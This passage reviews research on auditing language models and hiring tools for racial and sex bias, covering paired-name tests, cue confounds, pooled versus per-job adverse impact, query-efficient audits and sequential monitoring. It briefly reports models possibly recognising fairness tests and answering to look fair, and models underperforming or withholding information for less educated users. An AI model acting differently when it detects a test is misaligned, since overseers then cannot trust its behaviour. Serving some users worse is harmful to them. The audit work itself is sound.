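Gao and colleagues ran paired tests on 14 models from eight developers, released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real US postings for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs per model. The profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

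GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of these results would not be significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The gap also varied among OpenAI's models and among Meta's.

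| Model | Released | Advantage for white names (points) | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | Yes |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | Yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 | No |

The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

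The evidence for a reversal comes from a single old model, which is too little to show that models from 2023 generally favoured white names. Gao and colleagues suggest that as developers trained models to behave well, they first overcorrected the bias learned from human text and later brought models closer to neutrality. Testing that explanation would require versions of the same model from before and after such training. The evidence about later models is stronger because models from several developers favour Black names. This is still unequal treatment, though the difference is usually less than two candidates in a hundred.

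### Rating against ranking

The format of the question might also change the result. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave 14 models 600 invented requests for financial help. When the models rated requests one at a time on a five-point scale, they scored those with Black names 0.09 points higher than those with white names. When they ranked requests side by side, they placed those with Asian names 0.067 positions lower than those with white names, while Black names had no effect.

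In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether this reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. In each domain, they combined 12 base profiles with 40 names to make 480 applications. The models rated each application, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked applications in sets of four, with ties allowed.

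Before collecting data, the researchers planned 36 contrasts: four group comparisons in each of three domains and three formats. None was significant after correction for the number of contrasts, and the reversal did not appear. In hiring, Black names raised ratings by 0.047 points, about half of Lukk's figure, and changed the rate of yes answers by −0.2 percentage points (confidence interval −0.5 to +0.2).

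A test too weak to detect disparities would also find none, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would recover them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 at 0.48, one of 0.25 at 0.19, and one of 0.10 at 0.08, though the last estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. The original rankings could therefore reveal large disparities but not one as small as Lukk's 0.067. They then collected 12,000 more ranked places in hiring, which ruled out a penalty of more than 0.052 positions for Black names. They have no comparable bound for lending or triage.

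This is good evidence against large name effects in these five models, but a small advantage for Black names in ratings remains plausible. In both hiring and lending, the confidence intervals excluded zero before correction. Gao and colleagues also audited Qwen3.5-397B and found a 1.04-point advantage for Black names. In the ratings collected by Vohra and Ravikiran, the same model slightly favored Black names, but the confidence interval just reached zero. The two audits may have measured the same small effect with different amounts of data.

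Lukk's reversal may also depend on the materials or on forcing models to rank without ties. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran the original aid requests, both effects had the same direction as before, but neither was distinguishable from zero.

### List position and test recognition

A candidate's place in the list can also affect the ranking. Vohra and Ravikiran found that candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions, about twice the largest demographic effect in the rankings, although the data are not sufficient to establish that the position effect is larger. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found the opposite tendency in four other models, which chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Two of those models chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. An auditor cannot predict the direction of this effect, so each group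 must appear equally often in every position.

Lukk suggests that models may also detect an obvious test and give the answer that looks fair. Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among several claimants. When the requests differed only in the claimants' names, most models gave everyone an equal share almost every time. When the claimants' stories differed too, the typical model split the money equally in only 2 percent of race comparisons, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Chance differences between stories could account for part of this increase, because the average ignores the direction of each model's gap.

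Vohra and Ravikiran examined this explanation by showing models their earlier requests and asking what each was for. In one version of the question, the models chose from a list of purposes that included a fairness test. In another, they answered in their own words.

| Four applications to rank | Chose "fairness test" from the list | Described a fairness test unprompted | Ranked all four equal |
|---|---|---|---|
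| Same content, names from four races | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Same content, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Different content, names from four races | 70% | 2% | 0% |
| Different content, names from one race and sex | 74% | 5% | 0% |

The models ranked nearly identical applications equally even when they differed only in a hobby. A tie therefore doesn't show that a model has a hidden racial preference, and it isn't evidence of fairness either, since the model would have tied almost any applications that similar. Giving the models a list of options also exaggerated how often they recognized a fairness test. They chose "fairness test" for 74 percent of the sets that contained no demographic contrast, but rarely suggested it themselves. An auditor should therefore vary the applications' content when testing rankings, and ask about the purpose of the test without suggesting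 an answer.

### Hobbies, languages and descriptions

Résumés without names can still contain cues to an applicant's ethnicity and sex. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 anonymous résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with eight combinations of ethnicity and sex. For example, they added Mandarin and Hokkien to some résumés and volunteering at a mosque to others. They tested 18 models on the resulting 4,000 versions. A model could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from languages alone, while activities and hobbies were more informative about sex.

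In one experiment, the models compared each version with the same résumé without the added details. On average, the most successful group won 6.5 percentage points more often than the least successful. In another, the models scored every résumé from 1 to 100, and the gap between groups in how often they received the top score for a job was 6.3 percentage points. Résumés associated with Chinese and Caucasian candidates generally did best, and those associated with Malay and Indian candidates did worst. Asking the models to explain their decisions slightly increased the average gaps, but the effect varied too much between models to support a general conclusion.

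Some of the added details may be relevant to the job, as when a robotics club suggests technical skill. Tan and colleagues therefore also ran a test in which only the stated language differed, and the Chinese version won most often in all four models they tried. None of the postings required a particular language, but an employer in Singapore might still value Mandarin. Each group also had only five sets of details, so a few unpopular hobbies could influence its result. The study provides strong evidence that anonymous résumés still reveal ethnicity and that the details affect decisions, but weaker evidence that the models penalise ethnicity itself.

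Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, separated such cues for sex. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. In both roles, every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1.0 to 2.8 percent. But the male and female versions differed in their descriptive words, such as "decisive" for a man and "empathetic" for a woman, as well as in name, title and pronouns. The researchers then varied the two kinds of cue independently on 300 résumés. The results in the ordinary recruiter's role were as follows:

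| Model | Effect of male name, title and pronouns | Effect of male-coded words | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

An auditor who changed the descriptive words along with the candidate's sex would have attributed the whole gap to sex. For GPT-4o-mini, the words appear to account for all of the gap. The model could still disadvantage women if people describe them differently in real references, but the remedy would be different.

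### Why the audits disagree

These results are partly compatible, because a model can respond weakly to names and more strongly to other cues. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels in 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. It measured how each cue changed a model's answers and how closely those changes matched across cues. Two lists of names for the same race changed the answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of 0.99. The changes produced by African American dialect had an average correlation of only 0.49 with those produced by other cues for Black users. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues suggested a bias in favor of Black users and others a bias against them.

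Names also signal social class. If an auditor's Black names suggest a poorer background than the white names, a gap could reflect class, race or both. Comparing names of different classes within each race would help separate the two effects. A model may also fail to infer the intended group from a cue. In a check by Keita and colleagues, four models identified Black, Asian, Hispanic and Arab profiles correctly at least 98.5 percent of the time, but Native American profiles only 48 percent of the time and white profiles 8 percent, mostly because the models answered that they could not tell.

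Artificial profiles can hide an effect as well as create one. If every invented applicant is clearly strong or clearly weak, a small preference will rarely change a yes-or-no decision. The audit by Vohra and Ravikiran used twelve base profiles per domain, which may include few borderline cases.

The result can depend on what the model is asked, even when the applicants stay the same. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. It found that they were more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, but that most of them offered the women lower pay. An audit of only hiring or only pay would miss this difference. This pattern could also reconcile the callbacks that favoured women in the 14-model audit with the salary estimates that favoured men.

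The model and its settings can matter more than the patient or applicant. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 24 configurations of 17 models on patients in pain. None of the 1,386 comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction. Yet the same white male reference patients received the high opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses, depending on the configuration. The models' pain ratings were nearly equal across groups, but the evidence on opioids was less precise, and the first experiment, on four models, could not rule out differences of about 20 points.

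### Unequal answers to different users

A language model can also treat its own users unequally. Auditors can check for this with a different kind of paired test, which keeps the question the same and changes the description of the person asking. If the question has a known answer, they can compare error rates directly.

Researchers at MIT took this approach in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024). All the models they tested performed worse to some degree for users with less education, weaker English or both. The largest drops were for people with less formal education who were non-native speakers from outside the United States. The difference was much smaller among foreign users with more education, so an audit by country alone would have missed much of the problem. Claude also withheld information more often from less educated users.

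The tests covered older models, so the results may not apply to current ones. But they identify a harm that hiring audits cannot detect, because a refusal or wrong answer affects someone even when no one is choosing among applicants. An auditor should count refusals separately from errors. If a model refuses difficult questions from one group, its error rate for that group could look better because it answered fewer of them.

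### What a defensible test includes

A lender that plans to use a language model should test the exact configuration it will run, including the model version, instructions, question format and temperature. A result for yes-or-no decisions does not apply to rankings, and the lender should repeat the test for each new model version. The test profiles should resemble the lender's real applications and include many borderline cases.

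The auditor should use many names per group and at least one other kind of cue, such as languages or memberships. The auditor should also check separately that the model associates each cue with the intended group. Cues that could be relevant to repayment need their own comparison. When the model ranks applications, they should differ in content, and every group should appear equally often with each application and in each position.

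Even careful auditors can get this balance wrong. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, ratings for Black applicants appeared to fall by 0.32 points relative to those for white applicants. They then found that the Black names in that part of the experiment were on weaker applications. Comparing the same applications reduced the difference to 0.01 points.

The auditor should fix the main contrast and the largest tolerable gap before collecting data, then run some applications repeatedly under every cue to measure the instability floor. Planting a disparity equal to the tolerance shows whether the test could detect a gap of that size. If the lender will tolerate a 2-point gap but the analysis cannot recover a planted one, the auditor needs more pairs before reporting that the model passed. Once the lender starts using the model, the auditor also needs to compare approval and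 repayment rates among real applicants, whose incomes and histories differ in ways that matched applications deliberately exclude.

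## Auditing systems already in use

Once an organisation starts using a model, it builds up records of decisions about real applicants. An auditor with these records can examine the actual mix of applicants and the threshold the organisation used, but few outsiders get them. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained four years of recommendations from pymetrics, a vendor that screens job applicants for other companies.

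### A hiring vendor's records

The data cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. The researchers could not observe final hiring decisions, but they think employers very probably rejected most applicants the model did not recommend.

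| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to white rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

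The pooled rates easily pass the four-fifths rule, as pymetrics had reported in an earlier analysis. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues also tested each position where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. For each position, they compared every group's recommendation rate with that of the group recommended at the highest rate. They counted a difference as adverse impact only if the ratio of the two rates was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant in a z-test. For Black applicants, 136 positions met both conditions, and 82 remained after a correction that limits the false discovery rate to 5 percent.

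The 10.6 percent figure is therefore 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, and the other 974 remain untested. The 82 positions received an average of 488 applications from people who reported being Black, compared with about 89 for all positions. Part of this difference arises because a gap of a given size is more likely to be statistically significant when more people apply. The difference does not show that the models were harsher in the jobs Black applicants preferred.

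If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the top group's rate in the affected positions, another 11,513 Black and 29,320 Asian applications would have gone forward. These gaps remained even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model before a client uses it.

### How pooling hides a gap

*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, Stanford HAI's summary of the study, explains the difference between the two results with the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The invented figures below show how such gaps cancel out.

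| Job | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.57 against B |
| Warehouse | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.57 against A |
| Both pooled | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

Pooling can also hide gaps that all run in the same direction. Suppose an easy job accepts 80 percent of applicants from group A and 60 percent from group B, while a selective job accepts 40 percent from A and 20 percent from B. If 300 of 400 applicants in A choose the selective job and 300 of 400 in B choose the easy one, each group has 200 acceptances and the pooled rates are equal. With other application patterns, pooling can produce a gap even when every job accepts both groups at the same rate.

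The pooled figures at pymetrics seem to have hidden adverse impact mostly by combining the positions that had it with many others where the gaps were small. Full cancellation by gaps in the opposite direction was probably not the main problem, because only 4 of 877 positions showed adverse impact against white applicants. Grouping positions by occupation also hid nearly all of the adverse impact. The only occupational group with ratios below 0.8 was architecture and engineering, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

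The right unit of analysis depends on whose conduct the auditor is examining. An employer is responsible for each job it fills, so the natural unit is the position. A vendor's product is the model, so the natural unit is the model, and pymetrics used 42 of its models at more than one employer. Finer units leave fewer people in each test, so an auditor should also report the pooled figure and list the positions with too few people to test.

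Bommasani and colleagues also combined race with sex. They found that 43.8 percent of Black women's applications and 35.4 percent of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against their group, compared with 25.9 percent for Black applicants as a whole. This comparison exaggerates the difference because each group's selection rate is now divided by the highest rate among many small race-and-sex groups, which tends to exceed the highest rate among a few races.

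### What missing race data do to the estimate

About 60 percent of applicants have no recorded race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. The researchers had no names to infer it from. They expect their totals to be too low, because they could not count affected applicants who gave no race and could not test positions where few applicants gave one. Their reasoning is convincing for the number of people affected.

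The measured ratios could be wrong in either direction if applicants who report their race are accepted at a different rate from those who don't. Suppose 50 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white applicants are accepted for a position, for a ratio of 0.83. If 20 of the accepted and 30 of the rejected Black applicants report their race, their acceptance rate appears to be 40 percent. If reporting is unrelated to acceptance among white applicants, the ratio appears to be 0.67 and the position wrongly fails. The opposite reporting pattern would hide a real gap. When an employer collects no race data, the other employers' ratios stay accurate but provide little information about that employer.

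### Rejection by every employer

An auditor can also follow one applicant across employers, but only with a vendor's records. Of the people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10 percent were recommended for none of them. If each position had rejected people independently at the average rate of 41.8 percent, the figure would have been about 3 percent. Of the people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none, but that is only about 20 of 522 people.

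The researchers made the same comparison using Kline, Rose and Walters's fictitious applications and found that the rejections were consistent with independent decisions. The pymetrics models, by contrast, all judged an applicant on the same stored game results for up to 330 days.

Repeated rejection is not necessarily unfair, since some people may suit none of the jobs they apply for, and the researchers had no independent measure of ability. But when they ran 939 applicants through 495 models, even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied only to jobs similar to their earlier choices, an applicant needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

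### Auditing by query

Auditors without access to records can often still query the model with inputs they choose and observe the outputs. Each query may cost money, and the owner may limit the number of queries. To measure the lender's 12-point gap in approval rates to within 2 points, an auditor would need to query about 4,700 random applicants from each group. Measuring it to within 5 points would take about 760 from each.

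Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, reduce the number of queries by choosing each one in light of the earlier answers. They assume that the auditor knows the applicant population and a family of models that includes the one under audit, such as all linear classifiers. The auditor then repeats four steps:

1. Keep every model in the family that agrees with all the answers so far.
2. Find the largest and smallest demographic parity gaps among those models.
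3. If the two gaps differ by no more than 2ε, stop and report the midpoint.
4. Otherwise, query the applicant whose answer leaves the fewest further queries in the worst case.

The true model always matches its own answers, so it is never eliminated, and the reported gap is guaranteed to be within ε of the true gap. This guarantee also applies to any other model in the family that gives those answers. An estimate from a random sample is only probably accurate.

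Simple models can take far fewer queries to audit. Suppose the lender approves everyone above a secret income cutoff, and the auditor knows it is one of 1,024 possible values. Each query about an applicant in the middle of the remaining range halves the possibilities, so ten queries identify the cutoff. The auditor can then calculate the exact gap from the known incomes of A and B.

The advantage over random sampling shrinks as the model becomes more complex. For linear classifiers with d normally distributed attributes, Yan and Zhang prove that the number of queries needed is proportional to the smaller of d and 1/ε², where ε is the error, apart from logarithmic factors. With 20 attributes and an error of 2 percentage points, that is about 20 queries instead of 2,500. For some complex families of models, no method can do much better than random sampling.

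Choosing the best query in step 4 also takes too much computation for large families, so Yan and Zhang designed a faster randomised version that needs somewhat more queries. Outside auditors rarely know what kind of model a company uses, which is a more basic difficulty because the guarantee fails if the company's model is not in the family.

### Fewer queries to language models

Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, adapted active auditing to measure the difference in AUC between two groups for language models that score text. Because no one can list every possible language model, they train two smaller stand-in models to match the audited model's answers so far. One makes the AUC difference as large as possible, and the other makes it as small as possible. The auditor then queries the audited model on the texts where the stand-ins disagree most, and retrains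 the stand-ins.

The researchers tested this method on a hate-speech classifier that they had deliberately biased and on GPT-4.1-mini, which predicted people's professions from short biographies. They compared it with stratified sampling, which draws texts at random from each group, and averaged the errors over 20 runs.

| Model under audit | Target error in AUC difference | Queries with active auditing | Queries with stratified sampling |
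|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving, 41-fold, comes from the classifier with an artificial AUC difference of about 0.14. For GPT-4.1-mini, the saving was about fivefold at the stricter target and much smaller at the looser one. Its true AUC difference was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an estimate with an error of 0.02 might not show that a difference exists. An auditor of a commercial model would often need more precise estimates than these tests covered.

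The method also lacks Yan and Zhang's guarantee, because the stand-ins may be unable to imitate the model under audit. In these experiments, they needed roughly 500 to 750 queries to imitate it reliably. Their disagreements were still useful for choosing queries before then, but an auditor should not treat the range between the stand-ins as a strict bound.

### Asking only for differences

A model's owner may refuse an audit for fear that its answers to the auditor's queries would let someone copy the model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* proposes queries that reveal less. The auditor submits one person from each group, and the owner returns only the differences between the model's decisions for them. With two groups, A and B, the answer is +1 if the model approves only the person from A, −1 if it approves only the person from B, and 0 if it treats both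 alike.

The average answer equals the demographic parity gap no matter how the auditor pairs people. If the lender's auditor pairs applicants at random, 31.4 percent of pairs give +1 and 19.4 percent give −1, and the difference is the same 12-point gap.

The auditor uses the answers to learn a rule, called a bias probe, that predicts the difference for new pairs. As in the earlier method, the auditor queries a pair only if the rules that fit all the answers so far disagree about it. With a probability the auditor chooses, the final rule is wrong for at most a fraction ε of pairs. Each mistake changes a difference by at most 2, so the estimated gap for a known population is then off by at most 2ε. If the possible rules are simple enough, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

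In tests on COMPAS, German Credit and a dataset of student results, the probes generally had much smaller errors after 1,000 queries than random sampling or attempts to reconstruct the model, although reconstruction had almost no error when it found the exact model. The paper compares errors at fixed numbers of queries, so it doesn't report how many fewer queries the probes need. On COMPAS, the probes also beat the method of Yan and Zhang, but both errors were below 0.01 percentage points, so the difference is too small to matter in practice.

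The probes can also show where a gap is concentrated, for instance among pairs of applicants with particular incomes. They offer limited privacy, because an answer of +1 or −1 reveals both people's decisions, and about half of the lender's random pairs would give one of those answers. The paper proves that finding a small set of queries that identifies the model is computationally hard in general, but this is a worst-case result, so a simple model may still be easy to copy.

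An owner may show auditors a fairer system than the one in use. Deployment records help guard against this. In *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), the owner proves demographic parity on authenticated records of the queries its model answered.

### Monitoring a system over time

A single audit goes out of date when the owner retrains the model or different people start to apply. But an auditor who repeats an ordinary test every month will eventually get a false alarm. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) offers a test that an auditor can check after every decision and stop at any time.

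The test imagines a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the model is unfair. In each round, the auditor draws one random applicant from each group, and the gambler's wealth K changes to

K × (1 + λ(Ŷ_A − Ŷ_B))

where Ŷ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The gambler must choose the stake λ before seeing the decisions. With λ = 0.2, wealth rises by 20 percent if the lender approves only the person from A, falls by 20 percent if it approves only the person from B, and otherwise stays the same.

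If the two groups have equal approval rates, gains and losses are equally likely and the gambler's expected wealth remains $1. By Ville's inequality, there is then at most a 5 percent chance that the wealth ever reaches $20. The auditor can therefore declare the model unfair as soon as the wealth reaches $20, and the chance of a false alarm over the whole period of monitoring is at most 5 percent.

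Against the original lender, a constant stake of 0.2 would turn $1 into $20 after a little over 200 pairs on average. A real auditor does not know the best stake in advance, so the method adjusts it after each round and uses a negative stake if B seems to be favoured. The expected wait is at most proportional to

(1/Δ²) × log(1/(Δ²α))

where Δ is the true gap and α is the permitted chance of a false alarm. Halving the gap therefore makes the wait at least four times as long.

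The auditor can allow a tolerance by subtracting it from the difference in each round. Two gamblers then play at once, one for each direction of bias, and each needs $40 instead of $20. The wait depends on how far the gap exceeds the tolerance. For the lender's 12-point gap, a 5-point tolerance makes the wait about 3 times as long and a 10-point tolerance makes it about 36 times as long, not counting a further logarithmic increase.

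The test also works when a fair model later becomes unfair, though it can miss a gap that soon closes. An alarm is evidence that the model has been unfair at some point, so the auditor still has to check whether it is unfair now.

Chugg and colleagues compared their betting method with permutation tests, which shuffle group labels as CBS does, on data about credit defaults, the US census and health insurance. When permutation tests were repeated on each new batch without correction, they sometimes detected unfairness sooner, but only with a false alarm rate of about 50 percent or more. With a correction, they were usually slower than the betting method. When the model changed partway through, even the corrected tests raised too many false alarms.

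An auditor can monitor 50 subgroups with the same overall limit on false alarms by raising each gambler's target from $20 to $1,000. This makes the wait only about 2.3 times as long if the gap is constant, since wealth then grows exponentially. Collecting enough people is the larger obstacle, because each round needs a new member of the subgroup. A lender that wants to monitor equal opportunity must also wait months or years to learn who repaid.

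### The legal tests in December 2026

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, set a precedent by regulating hiring algorithms directly. It requires bias audits, but employers have considerable discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools. If an employer publishes no audit, outsiders cannot tell whether it has broken the law or decided the law does not apply. Bommasani and colleagues cite research that calls this "null compliance".

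The city's guidance also lets an auditor use data that a vendor has collected from several employers, and its worked example appears to pool all of that data. A pooled audit of pymetrics would have reported ratios of 0.90 or higher for all four racial groups in the table and missed the 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately, which an employer can do even where the law accepts a pooled figure.

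Federal agencies have retreated from disparate-impact enforcement. Executive Order 14281 put disparate-impact liability under scrutiny in 2025, and in 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion and the EEOC voted against the four-fifths rule. An audit can still matter in a private lawsuit under Title VII, but adverse impact alone does not prove that an employer broke the law. The court may also consider whether a less discriminatory method would have met the same business need. Bommasani and colleagues could not test for such alternatives because they did not see how pymetrics developed its models.

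Some states are moving the other way. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reports that California regulators consider existing discrimination law fully applicable to automated hiring, so employers cannot escape liability by blaming the software. In July, the state's lawmakers were also advancing new transparency, testing and governance duties for employers and developers. The article says the 40,000 additional applications in the pymetrics study came from "qualified" candidates, but the researchers did not measure qualifications.

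In a California lawsuit, the plaintiff claims that a screening tool from Workday, which sells hiring software, blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). The rejections alone would not establish group discrimination, because they could all have been caused by one feature of his applications that had nothing to do with group membership. The most useful evidence would be Workday's records of how the tool scored other applicants for the same jobs.

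Courts can order companies to produce such records, but independent researchers usually depend on a vendor's consent. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data. They suggest that legislators consider a right of access like the one the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers who study very large online platforms.

In the EU, the AI Act classifies systems that select job applicants as high-risk. Bommasani and colleagues give 2 August 2026 as the start date for the main duties, but the EU has since postponed them, until 2 December 2027 for hiring systems. A European employer can audit its hiring system before then, using the exception for sensitive data.
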